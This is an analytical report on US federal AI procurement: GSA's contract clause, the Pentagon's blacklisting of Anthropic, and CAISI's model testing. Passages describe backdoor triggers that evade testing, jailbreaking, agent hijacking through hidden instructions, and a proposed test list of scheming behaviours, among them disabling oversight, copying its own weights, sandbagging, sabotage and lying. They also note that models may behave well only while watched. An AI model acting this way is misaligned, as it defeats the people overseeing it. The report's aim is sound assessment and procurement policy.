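The practical problem is real, but excusing the integrator when a developer refuses to provide information would leave the agency with the loss, because neither company would have broken a promise to the government. The Coalition's alternative, which was better for buyers, was for GSA to negotiate terms with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those whose models contractors may use. GSA has far more bargaining power than a small integrator and already negotiates with some developers through OneGov.

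GSA made some concessions to contractors. The March version made the main contractor fully responsible for an outside provider's adherence to the clause. In June, GSA instead asked for "due diligence" in selecting and overseeing the companies behind the model. In the final clause, it asks for "best efforts" to conduct that diligence. A contractor can document those efforts, along with its flowdowns and its subcontractors' statements. The main contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause, but one that pressed a developer for test results and kept the emails will have a better defense than it would have had under the March version.

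Several other changes match specific complaints:

- The Coalition objected that a duty to report "any known non-adherence" would bury contracting officers in trivial notices. GSA limited it to material violations.
- It called an absolute duty of truthfulness impossible, since every language model makes factual errors. GSA now requires reasonable efforts.
- It said bidders could not price a removal-cost cap that the contracting officer had yet to fill in. GSA set the 25 percent limit.

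GSA gave way on some points, but it did not limit the clause's override of commercial terms to those concerning the security and confidentiality of government data, as the Coalition wanted. The wider override matters for testing because a restriction on probing a model's safeguards has nothing to do with protecting that data, so the Coalition's version would have left such a restriction in place.

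Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw "many improvements" in the final text but thought several parts could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). A GSA spokesperson said the agency had used the comments to cut duplicate work and make the clause more commercially workable.

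### Open-weight models

The flowdown problem is most acute for open-weight models, whose developers have no customers in the usual sense. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, although the developer has not published the training code and data. An integrator can run the model on its own servers without the developer learning that a government agency is using it. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), an association of government contractors, called the June draft's flowdown to these developers unworkable. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also feared that the draft would exclude open-source AI, according to Will.

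Nvidia, which publishes models as well as making chips, proposed a different principle. Bruce Andrews, its head of external affairs, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely adopted this. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies something in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. A developer that only puts weights online does none of that, so the flowdown appears not to cover it. The flowdown does cover the company that runs the model for the agency, as well as a developer that hosts its own model and receives the agency's prompts.

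Contractors also need not pass on the terms about foreign origin, ownership and control for open-source components or for a "fully open" model, meaning one whose developer has published the architecture, weights, code and training data. The exception does not cover models that are only open-weight. GSA may have reasoned that outsiders can examine how a fully open model came to behave as it does, but can learn much less from the weights alone. The terms still concern where a model comes from and who controls it, so a domestic open-weight model could meet them and be very easy to misuse.

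If the agency in the model-swap example used an open-weight model, the integrator could keep the old version running for the full trial and for as long as the agency needed it. A downloaded model doesn't change unless someone replaces it, and the developer couldn't retire it on 60 days' notice. But the integrator would have no one to ask for unpublished test results, and no one would be obliged to repair a weakness in the model. The integrator would have to add a filter, retrain the model or choose another one. The agency should therefore ask who supplies each safeguard, because a filter on the developer's own website doesn't come with the downloaded weights.

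### What counts as ideological content

GSA also had to carry out Trump's order on "woke AI" and OMB's memo M-26-04. Its June draft repeated the order's wording on neutrality, and the Coalition objected that this offered no objective test. The Coalition added that a model's neutrality depends mainly on how the developer trained it, yet an integrator could be liable for removal costs even if it had configured everything correctly. Four civil society groups also wrote to GSA about the bias principles: the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

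GSA removed most of this language from the final version. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the changes and said they showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". The supplier must now use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration with a political agenda could still read this wording broadly and pressure a vendor, but saw less room for abuse than in the earlier drafts.

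The list of things the government may test for still includes "unsolicited ideological content." Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported testing for bias but did not know what the phrase meant. She worried that officials could use it to label some content ideological and then refuse to work with the company.

The vagueness probably matters little for suspending the model, which the government can do at any time, or for terminating the contract for convenience, which any agency can do if it pays for the work done. It matters more when an agency wants to terminate for cause, because it must then show that the supplier failed to do something the contract required. "Reasonable efforts" gives the supplier a defense even if some answers are slanted. An agency could strengthen its case by stating in the order which topics it will test and how much paired answers may differ.

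Such openness would make a benchmark easier to train for. The March draft would have let the government withhold its test questions and methods, and decide whether to share the results with the supplier. A company that failed a test for ideological content might never have learned which answers the government objected to.

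## Pentagon contracts with AI developers: who decides which safeguards stay

GSA dropped its demand to use AI for any lawful purpose, but the Pentagon did not drop a similar demand it had been making of Anthropic since the fall of 2025. When Anthropic refused to give up two limits on the use of its model Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk to national security. Two courts have since disagreed about whether he could legally do that.

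### Four agreements outside the usual purchasing rules

In June and July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes based on frontier models, including for warfighting. Anthropic's agreement was to last two years and was worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon announced the same ceiling for each of the other three companies.

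*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) identifies all four deals as "other transaction" agreements, which the Pentagon uses for research and prototypes. The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not govern these agreements, so the Pentagon and the developer can negotiate almost every term.

Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. Those decision-makers considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, and preferred deals that they could negotiate, sign quickly and revise as the work went on.

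An officer who writes an other transaction agreement can include any test the company will accept, whereas a contract for a commercial product can generally include only the prescribed clauses. But the FAR's standard rights to inspect, reject and terminate don't apply to an other transaction agreement unless the officer writes them in.

Each prototype agreement contains success metrics. If a Pentagon official decides that the company has met them, the Pentagon can award a follow-on production agreement. A metric could, for example, limit how often a model deceives its users in tests. The metrics in the four agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the companies had to meet such a limit.

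Most of what the public knows about testing comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. Lin found that cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. They send it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and people. Anthropic doesn't conduct or supervise these evaluations, and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The Pentagon could therefore already test models itself, an ability that Vought's memo and the GSA clause try to secure for civilian agencies.

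### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and makes customers agree to a usage policy.

The Pentagon uses a different version, Claude Gov, which it has run on other companies' platforms since March 2025. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is also looser. It allows analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it has always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person's decision.

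Lin called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. If an analyst had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone told the company or the press.

Red-teaming a model also cannot reveal limits set by contract. Testers could send Claude Gov 10,000 prompts and find out whether it refuses such requests, but they would not learn that the contract bans mass surveillance. A buyer that wants to know which protections it has must read the contract and test the model.

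Usage rules are also easier to remove than refusals the model learned in training. Lawyers can quickly delete a rule without changing the model, but to remove a trained refusal, the developer has to change the model or supply another one, and the buyer then needs to repeat its tests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Questions about dangerous pathogens are routine for a public health agency but suspicious from most other customers. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

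### From a negotiation to a blacklisting

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all of its usage restrictions and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

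Starting on December 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon's position hardened on January 9, 2026, when Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He threatened two measures that are hard to reconcile. One was to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The other was to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

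Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies soon began to cut off access.

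Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Michael's memo had just described Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat, but on March 4 he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on March 5 the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws and two rulings

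Hegseth relied on two statutes for his determinations, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the company received the document setting out one of the determinations only on March 19, ten days after it sued.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
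| First ruling | March 26: blocks the designation | April 8: leaves it in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: strikes it down | September 25: upholds it, 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Struck down | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers secret sabotage, such as malicious code, but not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. Pentagon rules require the undersecretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael had assessed it himself while negotiating with Anthropic. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another AI supplier.

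The Washington court had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the dangers of a court managing military purchases during a war.

The same three judges decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority considered it reasonable to designate a supplier that had refused to allow these uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

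The two laws' different wording may explain part of the disagreement, since an American company is easier to describe as "any person" than as an adversary. But both laws are about sabotage and similar interference, so applying them to a published usage policy is still a stretch. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

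On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of purchases covered by the 2018 law, although other federal agencies may use Claude again.

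### Should a supplier set limits on lawful use?

The Pentagon's best argument is that the president and Congress should decide what the military may do because they are accountable to voters and software companies are not. If every supplier adds its own prohibitions, a commander has to know which model each tool relies on, and how its developer defines "mass surveillance", before giving an order. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call them in real time whenever it needed an exception, but soldiers under fire can't wait for a company to respond.

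Reuters quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar point for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier "reserving control" over lawful military uses. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in the uses Anthropic fears, which are mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

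On weapons, Anthropic argues that a developer knows where its own product fails. An army does not treat a helicopter's maximum load as the manufacturer's veto over its operations. Amodei told Michael that the limits reflected the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the limits.

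Amodei believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A model might combine millions of records, each held legally by the government, into a profile of almost everyone. Parnell's promise to obey the law doesn't answer this concern, because it doesn't rule out surveillance that the law doesn't prohibit.

Testing could help settle the argument over autonomous weapons, because the two sides could have agreed on a reliability test and lifted the ban once a model passed. But it could not settle the argument over surveillance, which becomes more dangerous as models improve. Whether to allow such surveillance is a political question, and Congress is better placed to answer it than a supplier or a contracting officer. Until Congress does, a contract term may be the only specific limit on it.

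### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement would rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. According to OpenAI, the contract refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies on these subjects, and the company runs the models in the cloud with its own safety layer and security-cleared staff.

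Lin recounts that Amodei dismissed this layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. His company was OpenAI's rival and had just lost the business, but it is unclear what such a layer can detect. A filter may block a request to track a named senator, but it will have trouble detecting mass surveillance if 500 analysts each ask the model to summarize an ordinary set of phone records.

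Still, OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage that a buyer or an auditor can test its cloud software by sending forbidden requests and counting how many it blocks. Nobody could test Anthropic's contractual ban that way. The arrangement also gives OpenAI more technical power over daily operations than Anthropic had, since the software can refuse a request during a mission. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a model would stop working at a bad moment, OpenAI's safeguards deserved at least as much scrutiny as Anthropic's.

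### Testing and trust

Michael's March 2 memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model and give it to the Pentagon, which then tests it.

The government later worried instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin observed that the official record contained no discussion of why the Pentagon's own tests would fail to catch this.

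The government had a reasonable scientific point. Someone who controls a model's training can teach it to misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger. Suppose the trigger is one specific six-digit number. If testers put a random six-digit number in each of 10,000 prompts, they have only about a 1 percent chance of hitting it, and if they miss, the model looks normal. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" during the appeal.

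However, the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, which left distrust of the company as its only argument. Wiley's alert, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, reports that the Justice Department also told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for national security systems. That exception is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a poisoned model could put a hidden flaw in the software, and contractors might miss it when they review the code.

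The designation could make suppliers less candid about test results. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its training and testing had shown Claude was unfit for a particular use, and asked for a limit on that use. It then faced a penalty that it expected to eliminate between half and all of its defense-related revenue. Another developer that finds a similar weakness may now keep quiet and sign the "any lawful use" term. The Pentagon would then have fewer restrictions on how it uses the models and less information about where they fail.

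### Models altered for classified work

Under the 2025 agreements, the companies were to build custom versions of their models for classified systems, partly by training them further on Pentagon data. Pistillo and Stix point out that the companies will probably never release these versions publicly. Outside researchers won't be able to examine them, and the models won't go through the specialist outside testing that some developers arrange before a public release.

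When a developer modifies a model for the military, test results for the commercial version, including any from CAISI's pre-release tests, describe a different product. Suppose the commercial version refuses 98 percent of requests for attack code. A military cyber unit needs attack code, so the developer trains the unit's version to comply, and it refuses only 5 percent. The 98 percent figure is still accurate for the commercial version, but it doesn't measure the risk on the unit's network. Smaller changes can matter too, because extra training on military documents may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals.

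When a buyer has a safeguard removed for its authorized staff, an intruder who steals a staff member's account also gets the model without that safeguard. The buyer can compensate with its own controls, such as allowing only 40 trained operators to use the model, logging every request and keeping the system off the internet. A contract that requires the removal should specify who provides these controls and who tests them. The tests should cover the model and the controls together, since the controls now provide most of the protection.

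### Putting reliability into a contract

Pistillo and Stix work with Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior and could benefit if the Pentagon ordered more of these tests. They want to turn two principles that the Pentagon already applies to AI, reliability and governability, into tests whose results have consequences. A reliable system dependably does what its designers intended and avoids undesirable behavior. A governable system lets its users switch it off if it misbehaves.

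For reliability, they propose testing whether a model schemes, meaning that it pursues goals its users don't share while hiding this from them. Testers would look for at least eight behaviors:

- disabling the system that oversees it;
- copying what it believes are its own weights to another computer;
- deliberately underperforming in a test;
- sabotaging a task;
- secretly reporting information to outsiders;
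- gaming the measure of its success;
- secretly using a tool it has no permission to use;
- lying about facts or about what it has done.

To assess governability, testers would also attack the restrictions around the model, such as a rule that a person must approve important actions. They would assume the model is hostile and check whether the restrictions still hold. The test is convincing only if the human testers are at least as good at getting around the restrictions as the model would be, and if the restrictions work as well in actual use as they did in the test.

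The Pentagon would run these tests first in a controlled setting and then in realistic conditions, beginning with unclassified information and low-stakes jobs such as processing documents. Before testing, it would write down the acceptable failure rates, the number of tests, and the time, resources and access the testers need. Pistillo and Stix suggest putting these terms into the success metrics of other transaction agreements, so that a company whose prototype failed would not get the production contract.

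This would be a stronger remedy than most in the civilian clauses, because the company would lose a large future sale and the Pentagon wouldn't have to prove a breach or calculate damages. It is also legally simple, since the success metrics are negotiable. The 2025 agreements predate the proposal, so the Pentagon would have to amend them or put the tests in later ones.

Choosing the number is harder. A perfect score has a margin of error, as with the Idemia algorithm's error-free result. A model that never secretly reports to outsiders in 10,000 tests might still do so about 300 times in a million similar tasks. Testers would need about three million tests without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million. Human red-teamers could not run that many, though a program could if the tests were short.

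Even that figure would be hard to apply to real work. Testers often provoke the behavior by giving a model a conflicting goal and an opportunity to act on it, a combination most office tasks don't present. The rate in real use could therefore be much lower than in the tests. It could also be higher, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well until the test is over. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that it is hard to build tests a model can't recognize, and that no existing evaluation can guarantee that a model is reliable. They describe their tests as a kind of background check. They would use failure rates to reject clearly unacceptable models but not to certify the rest, which is a realistic aim that a contract can support.

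The remedy still depends on the official who decides whether the company met the metrics. Some metrics may be subjective, and an official who wants the model in service could accept a weak result. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by giving the decision to someone outside the office that will use the model. It would also need testers with security clearances and experience with frontier models, who are probably scarce.

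A reliability term could lead a developer to remove safeguards. Pistillo and Stix note that a model can follow its developer's principles and still conflict with a government user who wants help with weapons research or cyberattacks. If the contract counts every refusal of a lawful order as a failure, the developer has a strong incentive to train refusals out of the model. The Pentagon should therefore list the refusals it wants to keep, such as a model's refusal to delete logs of its own actions, and test for those too.

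### What the defense act requires

Congress directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to write the requirements into its contracting rules. This directive is in section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The framework must address threats such as tampering, poisoned training data and model theft. Section 1533 requires a team from across the department to develop, by June 2027, a common framework for assessing AI models. Congress was still working on the fiscal 2027 act in early December 2026.

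Section 1513 mainly protects a model from theft and sabotage. A company could meet all the section's requirements and still deliver a model that lies to its users or writes attack code for anyone who logs in. The assessment framework could cover those failures, and the Pentagon could include the tests that Pistillo and Stix propose. But neither section sets a pass mark or settles whether a supplier may keep a limit that the Pentagon wants to remove.

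## Government testing by agreement: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Pentagon can test a new Claude model before approving it, but many agencies have no team that can do this. The government's main civilian testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. They get models through voluntary agreements with developers, often before public release, and no agency has to buy anything first. By October 2026 the administration had renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work carries the older name.

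### What the developers agreed to

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Such a memorandum usually records what two parties intend to do and creates few obligations that either could enforce in court.

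On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, on classified systems if necessary. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

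Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Suppose testers show a model 100 software flaws and ask for a working exploit for each. The commercial version refuses 95 times and succeeds four times. With its refusals removed, the same model succeeds 60 times. Testers can use the first result to assess the safeguards and the second to estimate what an attacker could do after getting past them. An agency testing under GSA's clause would normally have only the commercial version, so it couldn't run the second test.

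NIST has not announced how long before release the companies hand over a model, whether they may hold a version back, or who decides what CAISI can publish. It also has not listed the models it has evaluated, so a buyer can't tell whether the model it is considering was tested.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a second route to early access. According to the text the White House published, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead it. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

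Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". It can give the government access to a covered model and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before those partners do, so the public may wait longer. A developer that offered only three days would still be taking part.

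CAISI's remit is wider than the order's cyber benchmark. It also leads unclassified tests for biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, but wouldn't disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went over it with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Only participating companies were to get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to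 resemble the evaluations already under way, and that companies left out of the briefing could have trouble deciding whether to join. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

Critics doubt that the program is voluntary. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concluded that in practice companies now need the government's permission. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-of-center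 Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view in June.

OpenAI itself attributed the limited launch to the government, which is good evidence of pressure. However, both episodes happened before the framework was finished. They show how the administration treated powerful models that month, but it might treat a company that declines the framework today differently.

Suppliers that decline to participate could lose government work. The order does not make participation a condition of eligibility for federal contracts, but the unpublished framework could still link participation to purchasing. If it does, contracting officers who haven't seen the framework can't apply it, and bidders outside the program can't prepare for it.

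### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese open-weight models. It didn't need an agreement for these, because anyone can download the weights.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber tasks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading US models. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* places about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI estimated this lag by comparing the best public US and Chinese models over time, using their combined results on a set of benchmarks.

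The most detailed case is CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months old, but its cyber ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only about four months old. A buyer that looked only at the overall lag would therefore underestimate the model's cyber ability, which is the skill most relevant to an attacker.

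CAISI's summary of the assessment, NIST (2026), explains the scale behind these comparisons. A gap of 400 points corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If the stronger model's odds are *o*, a model *d* points below it has odds of

*o* × 10^(−*d*/400).

A 200-point gap lowers the odds of success by a factor of about 3.2. If the stronger model solves a task 90 percent of the time, the weaker one would solve it about 74 percent of the time, and if the stronger model solves it half the time, the weaker one would solve it about 24 percent of the time. An agency that wants help with routine letters may hardly notice the gap, but one that needs difficult software work probably will.

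CAISI tested separately whether GLM-5.2 was safe to deploy, since a capability score doesn't measure that, and got mixed results. The model seemed potentially more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the safeguards, and to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. But CAISI warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

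The hijacking result is probably the more useful of the two for an agency. An employee who uses the model through an integrator's service can't alter its weights, but an outsider can email that employee a document containing hidden instructions. A criminal who wants attack code can download GLM-5.2 whether or not the agency buys it.

These evaluations warrant some caution. CAISI's mission includes assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring US dominance of international standards, so it isn't neutral between American and Chinese suppliers. Its findings on GLM-5.2 were not all negative, though, which counts in its favor. Age is a bigger problem for buyers, because an evaluation from November 2025 describes a model that few agencies would choose a year later. An integrator may also have retrained the model or added a filter since the test.

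CAISI's published comparisons are also least helpful for the models federal agencies are most likely to buy. CAISI can report freely on a Chinese model it has downloaded, but for an unreleased American model it depends on the developer's cooperation and on confidentiality terms that the public can't see.

### A ban based on origin

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models with downloadable weights from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), reported that they considered the models a security risk that would take years to remove. They also wanted the country to build up American open models. Their report's recommendations do not bind agencies or suppliers.

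A ban on Chinese models would be much easier to write into a contract than a test. The contractor would promise that no part of its product relies on a Chinese model, and if that promise was false, the government could act without proving that the model had done anything wrong. Depending on the wording, the ban might also cover the tools a contractor's programmers use to write government software, though GSA's clause normally leaves those tools out.

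The best argument for a ban is that testing can't rule out a hidden trigger, as the government argued in its dispute with Anthropic. A buyer therefore has to decide whose training it trusts, and it's reasonable to distrust a developer subject to the Chinese government. But an agency can run an open-weight model on an isolated server, where the developer receives no data and can't change anything. The ban also wouldn't cover an American open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed, and an agency would still need to test whatever it bought instead.

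The ban could also be difficult to enforce. A contracting officer may not recognize a Chinese model that an integrator has retrained and renamed. The officer would need a statement of origin from every company in the supply chain, and small integrators may not have reliable information about a model that reached them through several other companies.

### What CAISI promised GSA

CAISI also helps agencies run their own tests of AI models. On March 18, 2026, it announced a memorandum of understanding with GSA to support USAi, the platform where federal employees can try models from different companies. GSA has described USAi as a place to explore models before deciding what to buy, so a test there can influence a purchase.

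The two agencies announced the following division of work, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) and GSA:

- CAISI provides tools and advice on methods, so that GSA can evaluate advanced models, choose benchmarks and interpret the scores.
- GSA contributes the platform and its reach across government, and the tests take place in employees' actual workflows.
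- Both produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies, covering assessments before deployment and measurements of performance afterward.

In their announcements, CAISI and GSA did not promise to test every model on the platform, to set a pass mark or to keep a failing model out of GSA's catalog. They also did not say that GSA would receive the results CAISI gets under its agreements with developers. The memorandum is between two parts of the government, so it places no duties on suppliers. GSA's AI clause, however, requires suppliers to allow tests and help with them.

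The two arrangements could work well together. For example, CAISI might help GSA build a set of 2,000 attack requests, and GSA could run them on a product under the clause and share the scores with 50 agencies. Small agencies would then not have to write their own test suites, which was the problem Zava raised about the clause. But USAi is a controlled environment, so an agency that connects the model to its own databases should test that version too.

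A new chemistry benchmark, DualChem, may become one of these tools. Scale AI, a company that builds testing systems for governments and businesses, developed it with CAISI and released it in October 2026. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government had picked chemistry as the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Experts assembled 600 realistic questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

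Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 percent correctly. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. They usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

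A buyer can't rank products on accuracy alone, because a high score makes an assistant more useful to an agency's chemists but also more dangerous if an intruder takes over one of their accounts. The refusal results are easier to act on, since an agency could restrict the assistant to trained staff if it answers nearly everything. Small differences in the scores also mean little, because with 600 questions, a score of 67 percent has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

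Scale kept the questions private, which makes a good score more credible but also means an agency can't simply download DualChem and run it. Scale would like to build similar tests for other subjects, so it has a commercial interest in the government relying on them.

### Agreements and purchase clauses compared

| | CAISI's agreements | June 2026 framework | GSA's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When testing happens | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | During the contract |
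| What the government can test | The model, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Covered frontier models | The system that staff use |
| Who learns the results | CAISI, with some experts from other agencies; rules on publication not announced | The government, which shares benchmark assessments "as appropriate" | The agency that runs the test |
| After a bad result | The developer may choose to fix the problem | The order sets no penalty | The agency can suspend the system or, in some cases, terminate for cause |
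| How a company can avoid it | Decline to sign | Decline to take part | Decline the contract |

Early access matters most when a flaw is built into the model. If CAISI finds before release that a model can attack power grid software, the developer can delay the launch or add a filter before any customer depends on the model. If an agency discovers this four months into a contract, it has to protect its own network first, and thousands of other customers may already be using the model.

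GSA's clause gives the government much more power after testing than the CAISI agreements do. NIST says the agreements aim to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements". If a developer disagrees with CAISI and releases its model unchanged, the government would need some other legal power to stop it. The export controls on Mythos and Fable are one such power, but they're a drastic way to deal with one weak filter. Under GSA's clause, an agency can switch off one assistant for its own staff while everyone else continues to use it.

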